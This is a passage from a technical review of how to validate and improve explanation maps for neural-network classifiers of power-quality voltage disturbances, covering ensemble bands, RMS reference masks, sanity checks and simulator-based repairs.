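A band between two percentiles shows the range of relevance across networks. To find how often a new network would fall inside it, sort the S scores at one time sample. If a new network comes from the same process, its score is equally likely to land in any of the S + 1 positions below, between and above the existing scores. The number of positions between the k-th and l-th scores is l − k, so:

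> coverage = (l − k) / (S + 1)

| Networks | Band | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Lowest to highest | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 5 | Lowest to highest | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |
| 19 | Lowest to highest | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| 100 | 5th to 95th score | 90/101 ≈ 0.89 |

The rule needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it requires the old and new networks to be interchangeable. It also applies to each time sample separately. If a map had ten independent stretches, each with coverage of 0.89, a new map would stay inside the band in all ten only about 31% of the time.

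Chen, Yu, Li and Lim tested the rule on their ensemble by leaving out each of the five networks in turn and checking whether its score lay within the range of the other four. The average coverage was 0.601, close to the expected 0.600. However, this test could hardly have failed, because among any five different numbers, the lowest and highest lie outside the range of the other four and the middle three lie inside it. Coverage is therefore always 3/5 without ties, and ties can only raise it. The result confirms that the software counts correctly but gives no information about the networks.

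The researchers tested the other methods by building each band from 20 networks and checking it on 20 more. Nominal 90% bands covered 82% of the new scores for both dropout and Laplace. Most of the shortfall comes from using only 20 networks, since the researchers' reference calculation gives 82% and 83%. A nominal 90% band can therefore cover noticeably less than 90% even when the method works as intended.

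The researchers also derive a limit on the error of the mean map. For maps with N samples and scores between 0 and 1, the error at every sample is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than:

> B + √( ln(2N/δ) / (2S) )

B is the distance between the sampled explanation distribution and the ideal one, which would include every network consistent with the training data, weighted by how well it fits. Adding networks doesn't reduce B, and neither study estimates it. With N = 640 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 0.23 for 100 networks. For five networks it is 1.01, which exceeds the full range of the scores and makes the limit uninformative. Actual errors are often much smaller than a worst-case limit like this one.

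### Does averaging improve the map?

The two studies got opposite results on whether an ensemble locates events better than a single network. Chen, Yu, Li and Lim found that averaging the maps of five networks raised the IoU on short events from 0.257 to 0.299. The improvement of 0.042 (95% confidence interval 0.035 to 0.049) appeared in all five test sets. In Chen, Yu and Muttaqi's study, every ensemble summary scored below the single network on both IoU and RMA.

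| | Lightweight network, noisy signals | Larger network, noise-free signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IoU, single network | 0.651 | 0.718 |
| IoU, ensemble mean | 0.671 | 0.699 |
| Short-event IoU, single network | 0.257 | 0.398 |
| Short-event IoU, ensemble mean | 0.299 | about 0.36 |
| RMA, single network | 0.613 | 0.671 |
| RMA, ensemble mean | 0.601 | 0.625 |

(The estimate of 0.36 assumes that the eight types with scores near 1 didn't change.)

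Chen, Yu and Muttaqi suggest that the type of summary and the network architecture may explain the conflict, because their study focused on percentiles and the lightweight study on the mean. But their ensemble's mean map had a lower IoU than their single network, while in the lightweight study the 5th, 25th and 50th percentile maps all had a higher IoU than the single network. The choice between the mean and percentiles therefore can't explain the conflict.

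The two studies conflict only on IoU, since the ensemble mean lowered RMA in both. Averaging rarely helps RMA because, if the software takes absolute values first, the RMA of the mean map is a weighted average of the networks' own RMAs. Networks with more total relevance get more weight. An ensemble averaged this way can't have a higher RMA than its best member on any signal. For example, a network with a total relevance of 10 and an RMA of 0.8 has 8 units inside the event, and another with a total of 40 and an RMA of 0.3 has 12. Their mean map has an RMA of (8 + 12) / (10 + 40) = 0.4, well below the unweighted average of 0.55.

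The results may also depend on chance, because the single network in each study came from one training run, and another seed might have given a better or worse map. The confidence intervals reflect variation between test sets but not between seeds. Neither study reports a localisation score for each ensemble member, so readers can't tell whether the single networks were typical.

Chen, Yu and Muttaqi offer another explanation, that combining ensemble members blurs the map because they rely on different features, whereas the Laplace variants stay close to one trained network and use mostly the same evidence. This fits the RMA results, since the mean of the Laplace variants matched the single network on a subset of 300 signals. It fits the IoU results less well, because the Laplace mean scored 0.700, almost as low as the ensemble's 0.699, even though the Laplace variants were similar to one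 another. For the lightweight network, the Laplace mean left IoU unchanged at 0.652.

That leaves architecture as a plausible cause, but the studies also differed in signal generator, training noise and occlusion step. The lightweight network's maps were also worse before averaging, so there were more errors to remove. Scoring every ensemble member separately would test whether luck played a role, and training both architectures on both sets of signals would separate the effect of architecture from that of the data.

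In both studies, the 5th percentile has a higher RMA than the mean. On short events in the lightweight study, the ensemble's RMA was 0.193 for the 5th percentile and 0.147 for the mean. For the larger network, the 5th percentile of the Laplace variants reached 0.691 over all types, compared with 0.671 for the single network. A low percentile keeps relevance only where almost all the networks assign it, which removes scattered relevance but can also remove the edges of an event. It suits an engineer who wants a few well-supported places to inspect, but not one who wants to measure how long the event lasted.

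Averaging can also mix a good map with a poor one. In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on different representations of the same heartbeats, with accuracies of 83% and 79%. For one abnormal heartbeat, the less accurate network's relevance lay in the first 25 milliseconds, while the other's lay mainly between 50 and 100 milliseconds, where a cardiologist had also found the abnormality. An average of the two maps would have been worse than the better one. Because the networks had different inputs and unequal accuracy, their disagreement is not an example of underspecification.

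### Does disagreement warn of a shift?

If disagreement grew reliably as signals moved away from the training data, an engineer could use it as a warning. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi tested whether it does by adding noise to simulated signals and measuring the spread across 100 Laplace variants. The table gives the average width of the 5th-to-95th percentile band and the average standard deviation.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Band width | Standard deviation | Band width with background harmonics | Standard deviation with background harmonics |
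| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 0.117 | 0.046 | not reported | not reported |
| 30 dB | 0.138 | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.043 |
| 20 dB | 0.134 | 0.046 | 0.129 | 0.044 |
| 10 dB | 0.155 | 0.053 | 0.158 | 0.055 |

At 30 dB, accuracy fell from 0.983 to 0.503, but the band widened by only 18% and the standard deviation rose by 4%. Neither measure rose steadily with noise. At 20 dB, the standard deviation was the same as on clean signals, and with harmonics it was lower. An alarm based on the standard deviation would not have gone off for a network that was wrong 70% of the time.

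The researchers conclude that wide bands were associated with degraded conditions in this experiment. The figures support this conclusion for the heaviest noise, but the increases at 30 and 20 dB are too small and irregular for a useful alarm. The table's values are also averages over 7,500 signals, so they are little help in judging how well the band would work on one recording.

The weak response may come partly from explaining the true class, because that class's probability limits the relevance of any stretch of signal that supports it. If noise lowers the probability of "sag" to 0.02 in every variant, and blanking the signal doesn't raise it, all the unscaled maps are close to zero. The band is then narrow even though every network is wrong. Maps for the predicted class would avoid this problem.

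The Laplace method may also understate the disagreement. Its variants are all close to one trained network, so noise that causes an error in that network is likely to cause the same error in most of them. The maps from a deep ensemble might differ more, but Chen, Yu, Li and Lim measured how far those maps moved under noise, not how much their spread increased. Movement doesn't measure spread, because five maps can all move to the wrong part of a signal and still agree.

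Band width was even worse at detecting a wrong mains frequency. It separated these signals from normal simulated ones with an AUROC of 0.54 at 47 Hz and 0.48 at 52 Hz, about the same as guessing. The network's uncertainty about its label detected both frequencies better, but band width did better on field recordings, so an engineer should monitor both measures.

The normal width of a band also depends on the signal. On clean simulated signals, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi found the widest spread for flicker and its mixtures, where many cycles could serve as evidence. They also found more variation at the edges of sags and swells, because an occlusion window there covers both normal and disturbed voltage. An engineer who used a single alarm threshold for all recordings would mistake these ordinary differences for a shift, so the engineer should compare each band with those for simulated signals of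 the same predicted type.

### Why agreement doesn't make a map correct

Changing the random seed affects only what the training data don't determine about a network. If the simulator makes a misleading pattern the best clue to the class, every well-trained network may learn to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, as opposed to underspecification, and would expect identically trained models to share the defect. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. If an ensemble were trained on the same photographs, its members' explanations could all identify the ink as the evidence.

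The same could happen with sags if the simulator's noise hides their depth but leaves the jump at the start clear. Every network would then tend to rely on the jump. Their explanation maps would agree on simulated signals, but all the networks might miss a sag that begins gradually in a field recording.

A simple formula shows why more networks don't help. Suppose the networks are independent samples from the same training process, and compare their mean map with the relevance that one time sample should have:

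> expected squared error = (shared error)² + (standard deviation between networks)² / S

If the networks' explanations share an error of 0.3 and vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected squared error is 0.100 for one network, 0.092 for the average of five and 0.0901 for the average of 100. Disagreement between networks reflects only the variance, which is a tenth of the expected squared error for one network.

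The coverage rule has the same limit. A band with 89% coverage should contain the score of a new network produced by the same process 89% of the time, but this doesn't show whether the scores match the physical event or what a good network should use. The band can be narrow and have exactly the right coverage even if every network marks the wrong cycle.

To find errors that the networks share, the engineer has to vary something they have in common, such as the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that give the same predictions and argues that much of the remaining disagreement between their explanations comes from the type of model, such as linear or tree-based. The engineer can't detect this effect with an ensemble that uses a single architecture.

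Varying the simulator is a more direct test for a classifier trained on synthetic signals. The engineer could train some networks on sags with sudden edges and others on sags with gradual ones, and also vary the starting phase, noise and sensor filter. If the maps for a field recording change with the simulator, the explanation depends on an assumption about the signals, which the engineer can then investigate. Neither 2026 study tried this. The test would still miss an error common to all the simulators, such as leaving out a type of sensor interference.

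## Checking explanations without ground truth, and repairing them

To find errors that all the networks share, the engineer also needs a reference that doesn't come from a network. For some events, the engineer can derive a rough disturbance mask directly from the voltage.

### A reference mask from the RMS voltage

The written rule that finds sags from their RMS voltage can also mark where they occur in the signal. Its measurement follows the international standard IEC 61000-4-30, which, according to Richard Lam, starts each one-cycle window at a zero crossing. A sag starts when the voltage falls below 90% and ends when it recovers to 92%, limits that Schneider Electric's *Supply voltage dips* gives as typical for low-voltage networks.

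At 3,200 samples a second, with windows of 64 samples (one cycle) and steps of 32, a ten-cycle recording gives 19 values:

> U_k = √( (x[32k + 1]² + … + x[32k + 64]²) / 64 ), for k = 0 to 18

The engineer divides each value by the nominal RMS voltage, which is 0.707 if ordinary cycles have a peak of 1. Neighbouring windows overlap by half, so each value can stand for the middle 32 samples of its window. If the ratio is below 0.9, the engineer adds those 32 samples to the mask. The first and last 16 samples of the recording get no value, so the engineer needs some extra voltage samples from before and after the recording.

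Take a sag to 60% that lasts three cycles, from sample 193 to sample 384, and starts at a zero crossing:

| Window (k) | Samples covered | Part of each window in the sag | RMS, relative to nominal | Samples marked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 129–192 | none | 1.00 | none |
| 5 | 161–224 | half | 0.82 | 177–208 |
| 6 to 10 | 193–384 | all | 0.60 | 209–368 |
| 11 | 353–416 | half | 0.82 | 369–400 |
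| 12 | 385–448 | none | 1.00 | none |

The mask runs from sample 177 to sample 400, which is 5 milliseconds too long at each end. If the voltage falls only to 85%, the two half-covered windows have a value of 0.93 and are not marked, so the mask covers samples 209 to 368 and is 5 milliseconds too short at each end.

The error depends on where the sag starts relative to the windows. It is at most about 10 milliseconds (32 samples) for most sudden sags, with deep sags marked too wide and shallow ones too narrow. It can reach 15 milliseconds for a sag that barely crosses the 90% limit.

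The engineer should therefore ignore 32 samples on either side of each marked edge when scoring a map. For the sag to 60%, that leaves 160 samples inside the mask and 352 outside. A flat map would put 160/512, or 31%, of its relevance inside the mask, so a useful map has to put clearly more than that there. A shallow sag of only one cycle may have no samples left inside the mask to score.

It is best to calculate the mask from the raw recording, using windows of 400 samples and steps of 200 at 20,000 samples a second. Otherwise, a mistake in filtering or scaling would affect the mask and the map in the same way, and both could show an event that never happened.

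This kind of mask would have made it possible to measure how much of the relevance in the Cadiz maps lay in the sag. Chen, Yu, Li and Lim write that in the less certain of their two windows, the maps emphasised a local deformation near the visible change in the waveform. That could mean that most of the relevance lay in the sag or that very little did.

The same method works for swells and interruptions, with different limits. Notches and short transients barely change the RMS voltage, so they need another test.

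### Simulated events on real backgrounds

The engineer can take an undisturbed stretch of a field recording and add a simulated event to it. The mask is then exact, and the noise, harmonics and sensor errors are real. For a sag:

> x[n] = b[n] − α · m[n] · s[n]

Here b is the recorded voltage, s is the sine wave that fits it best, α is the depth of the sag, and m is 1 during the sag and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the recorded voltage by 1 − α would be simpler, but it would also shrink the sensor noise. In a sag of depth 0.6, the noise would fall by 60%, and a network might recognise the sag by the reduced noise.

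The engineer should add the event at the raw sampling rate, so that its edges pass through the same filter as the rest of the recording. Adding the same event to a clean sine wave shows how much the real background affects the result. If the IoU is 0.40 on the clean wave and 0.25 on the real background, the background accounts for the difference.

This test covers notches, spikes and transients as well as sags, but the simulator still determines the shape of the events. A network that relies on sudden edges will pass if all the inserted sags have them. Real sags may also shift the phase of the wave, and grid conditions during a fault may differ from those in the calm stretches the engineer used as backgrounds.

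To test the network on real event shapes, the engineer can move a recorded sag to other backgrounds. The engineer subtracts the ordinary cycles before the sag from the sag itself, then adds the remaining voltage change to another recording at the same phase. If the label or the map changes with the background, the network is using something other than the event.

Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data*, prove a result for two-class problems that makes this more precise. Let D be the probability that the same event gets different labels on two randomly chosen backgrounds. In terms of error rates, their result amounts to:

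> D/2 ≤ error rate ≤ D

Suppose a network labels each sag correctly on 90% of backgrounds. Its labels on two random backgrounds then differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. This disagreement rate, D, puts the error rate between 9% and 18%, and the actual error rate is 10%. The engineer can measure D without true labels. But the result assumes that the network labels every event correctly on more than half of the backgrounds, and checking that does require true labels. For example, if a network misses a gradual sag on every background, D is zero for that sag even though the network is always wrong.

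### Replacing the highlighted stretch

The engineer can test faithfulness on a real recording with a deletion test that replaces the highlighted stretch with ordinary cycles from the same recording. If the stretch contains the whole sag, the result is an ordinary waveform, which should resemble the simulator's undisturbed signals far more than a half-blanked recording would.

Suppose the probability of "sag" starts at 0.95. If it falls to 0.03 when the highlighted stretch is replaced, but stays at 0.94 when an equally long stretch elsewhere is replaced, the map has highlighted what the network uses. If replacing the highlighted stretch only lowers the probability to 0.90, the network has enough evidence outside that stretch to give the same answer. A fall to 0.50 is harder to interpret, because the map may have missed one cycle of the sag or the network may also be using something else.

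Copied cycles also make the test less circular if the original map came from occlusion with zeros. Replacing each of the ten cycles in turn allows a comparison with chance. An uninformative map would give its highest score to the most influential cycle in about one recording in ten. That would be about two matches in 20 recordings, and six or more would occur only about 1% of the time.

### Comparing trained and untrained networks

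The engineer should repeat these tests on several networks, including some trained with different simulator settings, and compare their maps on recordings not chosen for clarity. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi show four combinations of recording and network for the Cadiz sags, in which the explanation bands had average widths of 0.017 to 0.053. Over the 104 windows they cut without manual selection, the average was 0.200, compared with 0.111 for simulated signals. Some of those windows contain no sag, which may explain part of the difference, but the chosen examples clearly understate how much the maps vary on field data.

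A map can also look right because of the waveform and the explanation method, even if the network has learned nothing. To check this, the engineer makes a second map for the same recording, using the same network design with random weights. If the two maps look much alike, training contributed little to the trained network's map.

This check matters most for swells. Occlusion removes 1.96 times as much energy from a cycle at 1.4 times normal amplitude as from a normal one. Both 2026 networks also keep only each filter's strongest response, which in an untrained network is likely to come from the tallest part of the wave. Blanking a short swell would then change the output more than blanking anything else, and the map would highlight the swell.

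For a sag to 60%, occlusion removes only 0.36 times the energy of an ordinary cycle, so an untrained network will probably not highlight it. A highlighted sag is therefore better evidence of learning than a highlighted swell. The lightweight ensemble's much higher IoU on swells than on sags is consistent with this concern, although the networks may simply have learned swells better.

One untrained network could produce an unusual map by chance, so the engineer should create about 20 untrained networks. If the trained network's map scores higher than all 20 on the RMS mask, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21. The engineer should also compare the unscaled scores. An untrained network gives each of the 16 classes a probability of roughly 0.06, so its relevance is usually tiny.

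Beating the untrained networks shows only that training changed the map. A network that learned a misleading pattern from the simulator would pass this test as easily as a good one.

### How many recordings are enough

Suppose the engineer tests maps from n independent recordings and none fails. The highest failure rate still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is:

> limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

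For two recordings, the limit is 1 − √0.05, or 78%. Even if 78% of all the maps were wrong, two maps chosen at random would both look right about one time in 20.

| Independent recordings | Failures | Failure rate could be as high as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 78% |
| 4 | 0 | 53% |
| 14 | 0 | 19% |
| 27 | 0 | 10.5% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 12.4% |

The engineer has to decide what counts as a failure before looking at the maps. A map could fail if it scores no better than a flat map on the RMS mask, or if the network's "sag" probability stays above 0.5 after the highlighted stretch is removed.

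Chen, Yu and Muttaqi's four maps come from two recordings, so they count as only two independent cases. Two networks will often make the same mistake on one recording, and windows from the same recording share its noise and sensor errors. Similarly, inserting 1,000 sags into one background recording tests many sags, but all with the same background.

The Cadiz dataset has 27 recordings, so even a perfect result could not bring the limit below 10.5%. The limit also applies only to the kind of recording tested, so a test on sixty clear sags gives little evidence about shallow sags and none about notches.

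### Adding noise to the training signals

When the maps fail, the obvious first repair is to train on noisier signals. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi write that their network would need this for robust use in the field, but they leave it out of their study. In their tests, noise at 10 dB lowered the average RMA from 0.665 to 0.600 and the average IoU from 0.708 to 0.584. Many of the test signals are of types on which any map scores nearly 1, so the scores for short events must have fallen much more than the averages did.

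At 10 dB, the RMA was 0.91 for signals that the network still labelled correctly and 0.55 for the rest. This gap may mean that a network with better accuracy under noise would also have better maps, or it may reflect which types of signal the network labelled correctly. It labelled only 12.4% of the signals correctly, and if most of those were flicker or harmonics, their maps would have scored well anyway.

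Chen, Yu, Li and Lim did train on noisy signals, but their maps still changed a lot when they added more noise. They altered simulated signals in six ways and compared the average map of five networks before and after. These are the results for the seven disturbance types that don't fill the recording:

| Change to the signal | Correlation with the original map | IoU between the old and new top-ranked samples | Change in IoU with the event |
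| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise at 30 dB | 0.29 | 0.27 | −0.095 |
| Noise at 20 dB | 0.11 | 0.21 | −0.104 |
| Amplitude up 5% | 0.66 | 0.49 | +0.004 |
| Amplitude down 5% | 0.70 | 0.51 | +0.020 |
| Four samples later | 0.82 | 0.70 | −0.019 |
| Four samples earlier | 0.82 | 0.73 | −0.004 |

The IoU on these types started at about 0.30, so noise at 30 dB removed roughly a third of it. Including some noise in the training data is evidently not enough to keep the maps stable. In the amplitude results, many of the top-ranked samples changed while the average IoU hardly moved, so relying on one score can be misleading.

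Neither study trained the same network with and without noise, so nobody knows how much noise training improves these maps. An engineer could find out with little effort by extracting real noise from ordinary field cycles (subtracting the best-fitting sine wave), adding it to the training signals of one network but not the other, and scoring both networks on inserted events. The test backgrounds should come from recordings that didn't supply the training noise.

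### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's settings more widely than real conditions vary, so that the network can't rely on any one setting. The best evidence that this can improve explanations comes from Jin and Rinard, who trained a network on one clean drawing of each of 43 German traffic signs and tested it on photographs.

The method places a randomly tilted or distorted sign on a background, then makes small pixel changes that maximise the current network's error. After the network trains on this image, the method usually reuses the whole image as the background for a different sign. The old sign doesn't match the new label, so the network has to learn to ignore it.

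| Training images | Accuracy on photographs |
| --- | --- |
| Drawings on new random backgrounds | 72.0% |
| Synthetic signs on realistic backgrounds (an existing dataset) | 79.2% |
| Drawings with the small pixel changes | 86.4% |
| Drawings on earlier training images | 87.3% |
| Drawings with both techniques | 95.9% |
| Real photographs | 98% |

Random backgrounds alone did worst, and realistic ones did only somewhat better. Accuracy rose much more when the backgrounds or pixel changes targeted the network's weaknesses.

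Jin and Rinard then compared maps from the last two networks in the table, using Guided Grad-CAM, a more detailed version of Grad-CAM. On real photographs, the maps from the network trained on drawings were more focused and matched meaningful parts of the signs. The maps from the network trained on photographs were diffuse and had no clear interpretation, although that network was slightly more accurate.

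Another of their tests supports the idea that the second network relied on backgrounds. When they altered only the background around drawn signs, its accuracy eventually fell to zero. But it also did worse on unaltered drawings, so part of the problem was that it had not been trained on any.

The evidence for the maps is a set of example images with no localisation score. There are no maps for the simpler training methods either, so it isn't clear which part of the method improved the maps. A focused map may also be unfaithful to the model, or focused on the wrong thing.

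For voltage signals, the engineer could vary the noise, mains frequency, starting phase and steepness of the edges, and add notches to the ordinary cycles of some sags while keeping the label "sag". The engineer has less freedom to vary the amplitude, because a sag is a drop relative to normal voltage, whereas a traffic sign means the same thing on any background. If ordinary cycles in the training data can have a peak of 0.85, a window of them looks the same as a window filled by a sag to 85%.

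### Fine-tuning on a few labelled recordings

Fine-tuning trains an existing network further on a small set of field recordings. Neither 2026 study tried it, so there is no direct evidence of its effect on disturbance maps.

Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues (2023), in *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data*, trained the same object detector on real street scenes and on images from a video game, then compared the outputs of each layer. The two detectors were most similar in the early layers and differed most in the head, the final part that produces the detections. This suggests that retraining the last layers might be enough.

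However, both detectors started from the same pretrained early layers, which may be why those layers stayed similar. The study also didn't compare attribution maps. In a voltage classifier, sensor noise affects the first filters directly. If one of them responds more strongly to noise bursts than to sags, retraining only the last layers can reduce its influence but can't make it respond to sags instead.

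Fine-tuning also uses up recordings that the engineer needs for testing. If 15 of the 27 Cadiz recordings went into training and the network failed on none of the other 12, the engineer could conclude only that the failure rate is below 22%. If all the sags in the training set came from one site, the network might learn that site's background harmonics as a sign of a sag, so the test recordings should come from another site. Fine-tuning also produces a new network, so the engineer has to repeat every check on the maps.

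### Using the maps to correct the simulator

If a map shows that the network relies on an error in the simulated data, the engineer can change the simulator and retrain the network. Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, did this for military and civilian vehicles in infrared images. Their real training images did not include the viewing angles in the test set, so they used 3D models to render vehicles from those angles.

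Adding the synthetic images to the real training images raised the detection score (mean average precision, which combines missed vehicles and false detections) from 90.0% to 94.6%. The average SHAP relevance inside the box around the vehicle also rose, from 39% to 54%, so here too adding synthetic data gave more focused maps than real data alone. But the synthetic images covered angles missing from the real ones, and real images of those angles might have had the same effect.

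The team then examined the 57 cases in which the detector had mistaken a civilian SUV for an armoured vehicle, the BTR70. In these cases the relevance lay on the SUV's hot bonnet, which resembled the BTR70's hot exhaust, whereas in correct detections it lay towards the rear of the SUV. The team made the body of the simulated SUV less shiny, so that its sides and rear looked more like the real ones, and retrained the detector. The mistakes fell to 24 and the detection score rose to 95.7%.

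For an anti-aircraft vehicle that the detector also confused with the BTR70, the researchers made the hot engine much darker in the simulation than it really is. This less realistic simulation also raised the score to 95.7%, and both changes together gave 96.1%. All scores are averages over four random seeds.

A simple model in the study explains why both changes can work. The weight that a classifier gives a feature is roughly proportional to:

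> average presence in this class − average presence in the other class

Suppose every simulated sag and half of the oscillatory transients begin with a sudden jump. The jump gets a weight of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in favour of "sag". If the engineer makes half of the simulated sags begin gradually, the weight becomes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The lowered cycles, which appear in every sag and no transient, keep a weight of 1. The relevance should then move from the edge of the sag to its middle.

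Mital and colleagues show example maps that focus more on the intended features after the changes, but they report no overall score for this. They also made the guiding maps from test images, so part of the gain may not carry over to new images. Their detectors trained on both real and synthetic images, which a classifier trained only on synthetic signals can't do.

The method also tests the explanation. If the maps attribute an error to sudden edges, making the edges gradual should reduce that error more than changing a feature the maps don't highlight. If both changes help equally, the maps didn't help choose the repair. The engineer should measure this on recordings that weren't used to choose the changes.

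### When to show the explanation

The table sets out a decision for one network and one type of event. The 5% and 20% limits are judgement calls, and an engineer who uses the maps to choose protection settings may want stricter ones.

| Check | Use | Use with a warning | Withhold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance inside the RMS mask | Clearly above a flat map and all 20 untrained networks | No RMS mask is possible, but the maps pass on inserted events | No better than a flat map or the untrained networks |
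| Inserted events on field backgrounds | Failure limit of 5% or less | Failure limit between 5% and 20% | Failure limit above 20%, or no test |
| Replacing the highlighted stretch with ordinary cycles | The class probability collapses, and replacing other stretches has little effect | The probability falls, but other stretches matter too | The probability falls no more than for a random stretch |
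| Maps from other networks and simulator settings | All mark the same stretch | They mark different parts of the same event | They mark different events |
| Real recordings, chosen by a written rule | Failure limit of 5% or less (60 with no failures) | Failure limit between 5% and 20% (at least 14 with no failures) | Failure limit above 20%, or only hand-picked examples |

One result in the last column is enough to withhold the map, and one in the middle column is enough to add a warning. The warning should name the problem, for example "tested on 20 sags from one site" or "other networks highlight only the start of this event".

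A withheld map can still be useful to the engineer who maintains the classifier. If the relevance lies on a stretch outside the sag, and replacing that stretch changes the label, the map is probably faithful and the network is relying on the wrong part of the signal. The engineer should then not trust the labels either until the network is fixed. If the relevance lies on the sag but replacing the sag barely changes the label, the map doesn't show what the network really uses, and an operator who saw it would have no reason to doubt it.
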